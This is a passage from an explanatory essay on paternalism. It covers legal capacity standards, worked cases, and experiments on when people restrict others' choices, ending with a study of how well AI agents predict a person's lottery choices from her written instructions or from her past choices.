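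In their example, a child has three days to finish a chore of size 3. Doing a portion *x* in one day takes *x*² hours, so the whole chore takes nine hours if he does it in one day but three if he splits it equally over the three days. Each day, he counts that day's leisure and his remembered past leisure in full, but future leisure at half. So on day 2 he leaves twice as much of the chore for day 3 as he does on day 2. He foresees this on day 1 and chooses the portion that seems best to him that day.

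Solving the example gives the figures below. They show how many minutes of work the child counts in each plan on each day, with each future minute counted as half a minute.

| Plan | Portions on days 1, 2 and 3 | Cost as seen on day 1 | Cost as seen on day 2 | Cost as seen on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child decides alone | 0.65, 0.78, 1.57 | 117 | 136 | 209 |
| The parent makes a small change | 0.70, 0.80, 1.50 | 116 | 135 | 203 |
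| The parent weighs all three views equally | 0.81, 0.97, 1.22 | 112 | 141 | 185 |

The small change lowers the cost on all three days. The last plan has the lowest total cost, but it leaves the child worse off by his day 2 preferences. Heifetz and colleagues prove that improvements like the small change are nearly always possible if the child correctly foresees how his preferences will change and his own plan doesn't already push any day's choice to its limit. One exception is a child whose preferences never change, who needs no help because he will carry out the plan he liked best from the start.

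This kind of parent overrides the child only in a weak sense. After doing 0.70 on day 1, the child would like to do slightly less than 0.80 on day 2, and the parent doesn't let him. But even then he prefers the whole plan to what he would have done alone. He is like Odysseus tied to the mast, except that he never asked to be held to the plan.

The result fails if the child misjudges his future self. Suppose he believes on day 1 that from tomorrow he will value every day equally. He then plans to do 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2, a burden of 108 minutes as he sees it, and no other plan looks as good to him. In fact he will do only 0.8 on day 2 and leave 1.6 for day 3. Anything the parent imposes will disappoint him on day 1. Telling him the truth will also disappoint him, because the burden he expects will rise from 108 minutes to 117.

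Heifetz and colleagues suggest that the parent should then choose the plan that minimizes the child's greatest disappointment on any day. In the example, with portions of about 0.67, 0.98 and 1.35, he loses, in his own view, roughly two and a half minutes on each of the first two days and saves about twenty on the third. This seems a fair exchange, but his day 1 self never agreed to it. The approach also depends on the parent knowing how the child's preferences and beliefs will develop. If she isn't sure, fewer interventions may be safe in every case she considers possible.

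Outside the example, an intervention can also create the approval that seems to justify it. The man who is glad he finished school might have been just as glad if his parents had made him take an apprenticeship instead. His gratitude would be better evidence if we also knew that he would have regretted leaving school. Parents can't observe both lives, but they can look at what happened to people who left school.

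### Two legal standards

Doctors and carers need a rule that they can apply to the person in front of them. In England and Wales, they follow the UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. They must assume that a person can make her own decisions unless someone establishes that she can't, and an unwise decision isn't enough to establish it. To lack capacity, she must have an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain that leaves her unable to do at least one of four things:

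- understand the relevant information,
- retain it, even briefly,
- use or weigh it in deciding,
- communicate a decision.

Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before they treat her as unable to. If she lacks capacity, they must act in her best interests. This includes considering her past and present wishes, the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. They may restrain her only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to the risk.

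The Act therefore reflects a narrow version of the argument from involuntary choice. A woman with no impairment who has misread a leaflet still has capacity, so others can correct her but can't decide for her. Adaptive preferences and probable regret don't count as incapacity either.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets this in a way that conflicts with the English approach. It distinguishes *mental capacity*, a person's skill at making decisions, from *legal capacity*, her power to hold and exercise rights, and holds that a lack of mental capacity is never a reason to deny someone legal capacity. Like Parliament, the Committee rejects tests based only on a diagnosis or on whether a decision seems bad. But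 it also rejects *functional* tests, which look at whether someone can understand and weigh information. It objects that people apply these tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that nobody can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind.

The first objection has some force against the Act. Suppose two patients are equally unable to weigh the risks of an operation, one because of a brain injury and the other because he has always been bad at judging risks. Only the patient with the injury can lack capacity under the Act, because it requires an impairment or disturbance.

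The Committee wants governments to replace substitute decision-making with support. A trusted person might explain the options, or a bank might provide information in plain language, but the disabled person decides and has a right to take risks and make mistakes. If others can't find out what she wants after significant efforts, they must follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not her best interests.

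The Committee originally defined a substitute regime as one in which the law removes a person's legal capacity, someone else can appoint a decision-maker against her will, and the decision-maker follows her supposed best interests. A correction to *General comment No. 1 (2014)* changed the "and" to "or", so any one of these features is enough. By that definition, the English Act creates a substitute regime, even though it requires carers to consider a person's wishes.

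Defenders of capacity tests can point to a man who is delirious after surgery and tries to pull out his drip. Support won't help him decide in the next ten minutes. The Committee demands respect for people's autonomy even in a crisis, but it could say that the man's real will is to recover. It would then be setting aside what he is asking for now because of his past wishes and values, which is much the same evidence an English doctor would use. The standards differ more sharply if someone has a clear, long-standing and dangerous wish and an impairment prevents her from weighing the danger. The Act may then allow others to override her, and the Committee would not. The Committee hasn't softened its position since. In 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship and all other forms of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

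### Three cases

The main positions accept different grounds for overriding an adult's wish about her own life:

| Position | Ground it accepts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard anti-paternalism | None | Applies even to involuntary choices |
| Soft paternalism | The choice isn't voluntary or rests on a factual error | Ends once the choice is voluntary |
| Libertarian paternalism | She would choose differently with full information and self-control | Every option stays open |
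| Means paternalism | She has chosen a bad means to her own goal | Leaves her goals alone |
| Capability approach | Her preference is adaptive | Provides the opportunity and lets her decline it |
| Heifetz and colleagues | Her later self would object | Every stage must gain or, failing that, the greatest disappointment must be as small as possible |
| Hard paternalism | It would be better for her, even if her choice is voluntary | The benefit must be worth the loss of autonomy |
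| Mental Capacity Act 2005 | An impairment makes her unable to decide | Best interests, with no more restriction than necessary |
| UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | None based on disability or poor decision-making skills | If nobody can establish her wishes, others interpret them |

#### A mistaken request for medicine

Suppose your friend has a headache and asks you to buy her some aspirin. She has forgotten that she takes a blood thinner, and the combination could make her bleed. If you can ring her, you should tell her, and you probably won't need to override her request. If you can't reach her, you could bring a painkiller that is safe for her instead. Soft paternalists can approve because you corrected a factual mistake, means paternalists because you served her own goal, and libertarian paternalists because she is still free to buy aspirin herself.

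If she answers the phone and says that she knows about the bleeding but only aspirin works for her, she is no longer making a mistake. Unless she is likely to regret her choice, only a hard paternalist still has a reason to override her. You may still refuse to buy the aspirin, just as you may refuse to buy her cigarettes.

#### A competent refusal of treatment

A Jehovah's Witness, awake and calm, refuses a blood transfusion and understands that she will probably die without it. She has capacity under the English Act, so the Act doesn't protect a doctor who gives her blood anyway. The UN Committee would also leave the decision to her.

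Her doctor may think she is wrong about what God requires. If that counts as a factual error, soft paternalism permits the transfusion, but it also permits people to override almost anyone whose religion they think false. A soft paternalist can avoid this by correcting only errors that the patient could recognize by her own standards, such as a mistake about her chances of survival. Appealing to informed preferences raises the same problem, because if a fully informed person would know whether the religion is true, the doctor has to answer that question for the patient.

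Her later self doesn't settle the matter either. If the doctor transfuses her, she may wake up grateful or horrified, but if he doesn't, there may be no later self to object. The model of the child with the chore doesn't help here, because the child exists on all three days whatever the parent does. A hard paternalist who thinks survival matters more than autonomy could still favour the transfusion, but he would be replacing her view of what makes life worth living with his own.

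#### Schooling that a woman learned not to want

An aid organization offers Meena free evening classes. Her family taught her that reading is for men, and she says she doesn't want to learn. Nobody is threatening her and she knows what a school is, so a soft paternalist will probably accept her answer. It is hard to say what she would want if she were better informed, because an education would change her values as well as her knowledge. Whether she is made to attend or left at home, she might be equally glad of it two years later.

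The argument from adaptive preferences looks stronger. Her family had a nosy preference about her education, and they got their way by teaching her to share it. If their wish deserved no weight, it seems odd to give it full weight because she now shares it. But the preference is now her own, and she may have other reasons for refusing, such as a long working day or a husband who would punish her for going. A helper who attributes her refusal only to her upbringing will miss these reasons.

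On the capability approach, the organization should keep the offer open, hold the classes when Meena can attend and perhaps let her sit in on one before she decides, but it shouldn't force her to go. If Meena has a ten-year-old daughter who also says no, the daughter's refusal counts for much less. The girl has had little chance to form her own view of reading, and some schooling is the best way to give her that chance.

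## Evidence on how well people and their helpers choose

To justify overriding Meena or the friend who smokes, a helper has to be right about things such as what the person has misunderstood or would want if they knew more. Economists have tested what people do when they can restrict a stranger's options. Their experiments also give some evidence on how badly people choose without restrictions and how well they can express what they want.

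### Imposing patience on strangers

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, put 303 people in a Cologne laboratory in charge of other participants' options. Each of these helpers saw several menus of payments that a recipient might choose from. One menu offered:

- €15 in six months,
- €2 today and €9 in six months,
- €4 today and €2 in six months.

Helpers could remove any options as long as at least one remained. On this menu, 31 percent of helpers removed the last option and 15 percent removed the middle one. Across the four main menus, helpers removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time and the most patient one only 5 percent.

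Most of these removals are hard to explain as anything but paternalism. Helpers gained nothing from removing an option, and they could have sent the recipient a message or marked the option as a bad idea instead. Removing it also couldn't spare the recipient effort or temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the available one he ranked highest. When helpers removed something, about two-thirds of the time they said the smaller menu was better for the recipient. About a quarter of the time they said it was worse, so a minority may have been careless or confused.

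The helpers' preferences were nosy in the sense used here because the outcomes differed only in someone else's payments. In the main rounds, 38 percent of helpers never acted on such a preference by removing an option, and 45 percent consistently set a minimum level of patience on at least one menu.

#### Mistakes or ideals

Economists often defend interventions of this kind as a way to correct *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is immediate. To test whether the helpers had this in mind, the researchers delayed every payment by a week in some rounds. If helpers were correcting for present bias, they should have removed fewer options in these rounds. They did expect recipients to choose more patiently, but they removed options at least as often. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general.

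A helper who knows little about the person she is helping may reason from her own case. A smoker who wishes she could quit might hide a friend's cigarettes because she expects him to share her weakness. Ambuehl and colleagues call this *mistakes-projective* paternalism. Someone who has never wanted a cigarette might hide them because she can't see what he would lose, which they call *ideals-projective* paternalism.

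If helpers project their mistakes, the least patient should be the strictest, because they know how strong the temptation is, but if they project their ideals, the most patient should be the strictest. A few days before the laboratory session, the researchers asked the helpers to choose between earlier and later payments for themselves. Among helpers who removed any options, the most patient let recipients take about €1 less today than the least patient did. This fits the projection of ideals, and the difference is substantial because the largest immediate payment on each menu was between €4 and €6.

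The pattern also appeared in opinions about real policies. The researchers asked 403 people living in Germany about several policies, including higher taxes on alcohol and tobacco in Switzerland. Non-smokers supported the tobacco tax more than smokers did, and frequent binge drinkers supported the alcohol tax less than others did. Participants who had been stricter in the laboratory also supported more restriction. Opinions about the Swiss alcohol tax were especially nosy because the participants lived in another country, though some may have been thinking of drunk drivers.

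#### What helpers do with information

The helpers did pay attention to what recipients thought of their own choices. In some rounds, they learned whether the recipient described himself as patient or impatient, and whether he was happy about this or often regretted his decisions. They let impatient recipients who had regrets take about 31 cents less today than impatient recipients who were happy with how they were. A person's own regret is the sort of evidence means paternalists ask for.

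Without such evidence, helpers based their guesses on themselves. Among helpers who removed options, the least patient expected recipients to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient expected, although all were guessing about the same population. Psychologists call this the *false consensus effect*. Because of it, patient helpers' limits affected more people than impatient helpers' limits did, although both groups expected to affect about the same number. Most helpers who removed options overestimated how many people their limits would affect, but 30 percent of the most patient quarter underestimated the number, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter. Telling helpers how other people had chosen didn't reduce the bias.

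These results support the argument that people usually know their own lives better than outsiders do. They also support a more specific objection to paternalism, that a helper's sense of what someone else would want on reflection may partly come from what she wants herself. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the pattern is a mistake. A patient helper may believe that strangers share her values, which is a factual claim we can check, or that they *ought* to share them, which we couldn't refute by surveying them.

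The helpers were also choosing for people they had never met, whereas a friend may know that you have tried to quit smoking three times, and a doctor has treated similar patients. Ambuehl and colleagues want to repeat the study with professionals such as doctors and policy makers. Training in economics may not do much to stop helpers from imposing their own preferences. *Doing good with other people's money* compares students of economics, environmental economics and environmental social science in an experiment about giving to an environmental project. Students were generally willing to let others choose freely, within limits. The economists, whose subject usually treats consumers as the best judges of their own interests, were no less likely to restrict others, and the restrictions they set were closer to their own preferences.

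Nobody in the Cologne experiment had to pay for interfering. In Sen's conflict, Prude and Lewd both prefer the swap only if each cares more about the other's reading than about their own. The experiment therefore shows that nosy preferences are common, but not that they are strong enough to produce the conflict. Ambuehl and colleagues say it is still an open question how much people would give up to restrict others.

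### Patches or money

Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) ran an experiment that closely resembles the case of the friend who asks for cigarettes and gets nicotine patches. In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, they let people donate to a smoker with diabetes who was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the shop price. Suppose, to use invented figures, that he would pay €10 for patches that cost €30. If you give him €30 in cash, he will buy something he values more than the patches. A pure altruist, who wants him to be well off by his own standards, should therefore give money.

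The researchers let one group of participants donate only money and another only patches. The patch group donated 40 percent more on average. When participants could give both, more than 90 percent of the donations were in patches. The results held in further experiments that varied the framing, replaced money with food stamps, or replaced patches with exercise.

Many donors therefore seem to be paternalistic altruists about health. If they are, and if nosy preferences should count, governments that ignore what people would pay for their neighbours' safety probably spend too little on saving lives.

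It is less clear why the donors preferred patches. They may have thought the patient's addiction was leading him to make a mistake, or they may have valued health more than he did. His low valuation of the patches is also hard to interpret, since he may be content to smoke, short of money, or doubtful that patches work. A donor who guesses that the patient is short of money has a reason to send cash, while one who thinks he underestimates the patches could send some with an explanation.

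Giving patches also takes nothing away from the patient, who can leave them unused. A donor who would send patches might refuse to confiscate the patient's cigarettes, so willingness to steer people with gifts doesn't imply willingness to remove their options.

### Removing a choice or supplying a fact

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, tested how much this difference matters to the public. They ran two studies, with 8,004 and 6,033 participants recruited to resemble the US adult population. Each participant acted as a spectator to one online worker's choice between a certain bonus of $4 and a gamble with an equal chance of $10 or nothing.

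The researchers told the spectator that the worker was wrong about the odds and would therefore pick the gamble, but would prefer the $4 if he knew the true odds. Some spectators could make a *hard* intervention, giving him the $4 and taking away his choice. Others could make a *soft* one, telling him the true odds and letting him choose. In either case, a worker who followed his own preferences would end up with the $4. In the first study, about a third of the spectators who could make the hard intervention did so, compared with more than 85 percent of those who could make the soft one. In the second study, the figures were 35.4 percent for the hard intervention and 82.5 percent for the soft one.

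Spectators took the choice away about as often when the worker had miscalculated the odds himself (33.5 percent) as when he had received false information (30 percent). Republicans also behaved much like other spectators. Bartling and colleagues suggest that political disputes over paternalism may be more about what such policies achieve than about whether those results would justify them.

#### Why spectators hold back

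The second study also asked a separate group of spectators to choose one of the two payments for the worker, without the option of letting him decide. In this group, 69.8 percent gave him the $4. Combining the three groups gives an estimate of how many people hold each view:

| What the spectator would do | Estimated share | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Take the choice away or correct the odds | 35.4% | Share who took it away |
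| Correct the odds but not take the choice away, though thinking the $4 better for the worker | 34.4% | 69.8 − 35.4 |
| Correct the odds, though thinking the gamble better for the worker | 12.7% | 82.5 − 69.8 |
| Neither | 17.5% | 100 − 82.5 |

Bartling and colleagues call the people in the second row libertarian paternalists. They count those in the first and last rows as welfarists, because these people's decisions depend only on which payment they think is better for the worker. This use of "welfarist" is broader than the earlier one, because it includes people in the last row, who disregard what the worker prefers.

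Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers never saw the same person choose in all three situations. To calculate the shares, they assumed that people are consistent in certain ways, for example that anyone who would take the choice away would also correct the odds. The results fit this assumption but don't show that any particular person is consistent in these ways.

The gamble is also worth $5 on average, a dollar more than the certain payment, so a spectator might think the worker should take it whatever he prefers. About 30 percent of the spectators who had to decide for him chose the gamble, and spectators who liked risk were more likely to do so than cautious ones. This looks like the projection of ideals again, even though the researchers had told everybody what the worker wanted. Some of the reluctance to impose the $4 therefore came from disagreement with his preference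 rather than respect for his freedom.

#### The worker and the man at the bridge

Like Mill's man at the unsafe bridge, the worker is about to get something he doesn't want because he doesn't know a fact. A soft paternalist in Feinberg's sense may stop the man if there is no time to warn him, and by the same reasoning may take away the worker's choice if nobody can tell him the odds. Yet about two-thirds of the spectators in that situation left the worker's choice in place. Perhaps they would have stopped the man at the bridge, since he could drown and the worker could lose only a bonus. The experiment doesn't test how higher stakes would change their answers.

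The results are encouraging for advocates of libertarian paternalism, because correcting a mistake without removing any options appeals to people who disagree about many other things. But popularity doesn't justify a policy. If people have a right to make their own mistakes, that right doesn't depend on how many Americans would respect it.

### How people do when left to choose

People in the Cologne experiment usually chose well when left alone, even by the standards of the strictest helpers. The helpers' motives would matter less if people had usually chosen badly. When the researchers let participants choose for themselves from the same menus, 78 percent of choices were for the most patient option, 14 percent for the middle one and 8 percent for the least patient. Helpers who removed options believed that their limits would change the choices of about 10 percent of people, but the true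 figure was about 6 percent, so most of the time they removed options that the recipient wouldn't have chosen.

The few who would have taken €4 today and €2 in six months instead of €15 in six months would have given up €9 in total. Somebody who needs €4 today for the bus to a job interview might be right to accept that loss, and a helper can't tell him from a careless person by looking at the choice. Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether the restrictions did any good. They observe that if the most patient option is best for everybody, removing the others can only help, because it prevents mistakes, but if any loss of freedom makes a person worse off, removing them can only do harm.

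In the American experiment, leaving the workers alone made them worse off by their own standards, because the researchers had chosen workers whose mistake led them to the payment they liked less. Telling them the odds would have worked as well as taking away their choice. So evidence that people choose badly supports overriding them only if it also shows that they would keep choosing badly after being told what they were missing, or that nobody could tell them in time.

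#### Judging the results of aid

An aid organization faces the same issue when it decides whether to give poor families food or money. It could randomly assign villages to receive either food or cash of equal value, then weigh the children and ask the families what they bought. If the children grew equally well, the organization could no longer defend food parcels as better for child nutrition. If children in the cash villages grew less well, the case for food would be stronger, and it wouldn't be purely paternalistic, since the children didn't decide how to spend the money.

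Results about the adults would be harder to interpret. Suppose the parents who got cash ate a little less and repaired the roof. Researchers could measure both in a trial, but they couldn't conclude that the parents had done worse unless they knew that food mattered more to the parents than a dry house. The organization might reply that the parents underestimate how much hunger harms their own health. It could test that claim by explaining the risks to some of them and seeing whether they spend the money differently.

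Some reasons for letting people choose, such as Sugden's, don't depend on such results. Mill valued the practice people get in judging for themselves, which an experiment built around a single bonus can't measure. Researchers can measure how much people care about deciding for themselves, and Ambuehl and colleagues cite several studies in which people were willing to pay to do so. A welfarist can count this as part of their welfare. Someone who thinks that choosing is good even for people who don't care about it would say that the measurement leaves something out.

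### How well instructions express what people want

A helper who follows people's requests relies on them being able to say what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people can do this, using a helper that had no goals of its own. In their example, a traveller tells an artificial intelligence (AI) agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might book a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it.

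In their experiment, each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. The researchers set up two agents for each person, both using Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. One agent received only the 13 choices and the other only the instructions. The participant then made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many each agent had predicted correctly. Because the agents' decisions could determine the participant's bonus, people had a reason to write useful instructions.

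The analysis covers 267 adults in the United States. On average, the agent given a person's past choices correctly predicted 74 percent of their new ones, compared with 71 percent for the agent given written instructions and 65 percent for an agent with no information about the person. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, unless both were easy ones where almost everybody would choose the same lottery.

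The 3-point difference is reliable but small, less than half a question in 13. The gap between 65 and 71 percent is just as relevant to a helper. An agent with no information about the person has to rely on what people generally choose, like the outsiders in Mill's argument. A few imperfect sentences from the person improved on that. The experiment therefore supports both asking people what they want and watching what they do.

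#### What the instructions left out

The participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When the researchers had Claude write a description of each person's preferences from the 13 choices, an agent using it predicted 73 percent of the new choices. So most of the useful information could be written down, but the participants had left it out. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546. Descriptions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than the participants' own instructions.

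The results varied widely between participants. Past choices worked better for 46 percent of them, written instructions worked better for 28 percent, and the two did equally well for 27 percent (the figures are rounded). Part of this variation depended on how closely people's choices followed expected utility theory. Some participants made combinations of choices that the theory rules out, like the earlier one involving $500,000 and $2.5 million. Past choices had no clear advantage for participants who made none of these combinations, but the advantage grew with the number a participant made. Ellis and Huang suggest that the participants who made them have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe than to act on.

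Participants were poor at telling which method suited them when they had to choose one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding those for whom the agents did equally well, 56 percent chose the better one, which isn't reliably different from chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate. A helper therefore can't find out which method suits someone just by asking whether to go by what they say or by what they do.

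#### When words and choices disagree

The experiment is about standing instructions, which have to cover cases the writer hasn't seen. A friend with a broken leg who asks for detective novels has a much easier task. Ellis and Huang's results are more relevant to people who leave general directions, such as a patient who writes down how she wants doctors to treat her if she loses consciousness. Even there, we should be careful about applying results from lotteries, because people may find it easier to describe what matters to them about dying than about small gambles.

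The researchers also measured success by what people chose later, which assumes that those choices show what they want. This is reasonable for lotteries whose odds the participant can see. It would be a bad measure for someone who writes "don't let me take long shots" because she knows she can't resist them. An agent that had seen her past choices would correctly predict that she would take the long shots, and would score higher than an agent that followed her instruction. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences differ, for example because of present bias, a person's true preferences may be unclear.

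The researchers gave an agent both a person's written instructions and her past choices, and looked at questions on which the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 49 percent. Following either one does not override the person in favour of the helper's own ideals, since both are hers. But a helper who follows her past choices against her explicit instructions is still giving illiberal assistance, and needs some reason to think that the instructions are the mistake rather than the choices.
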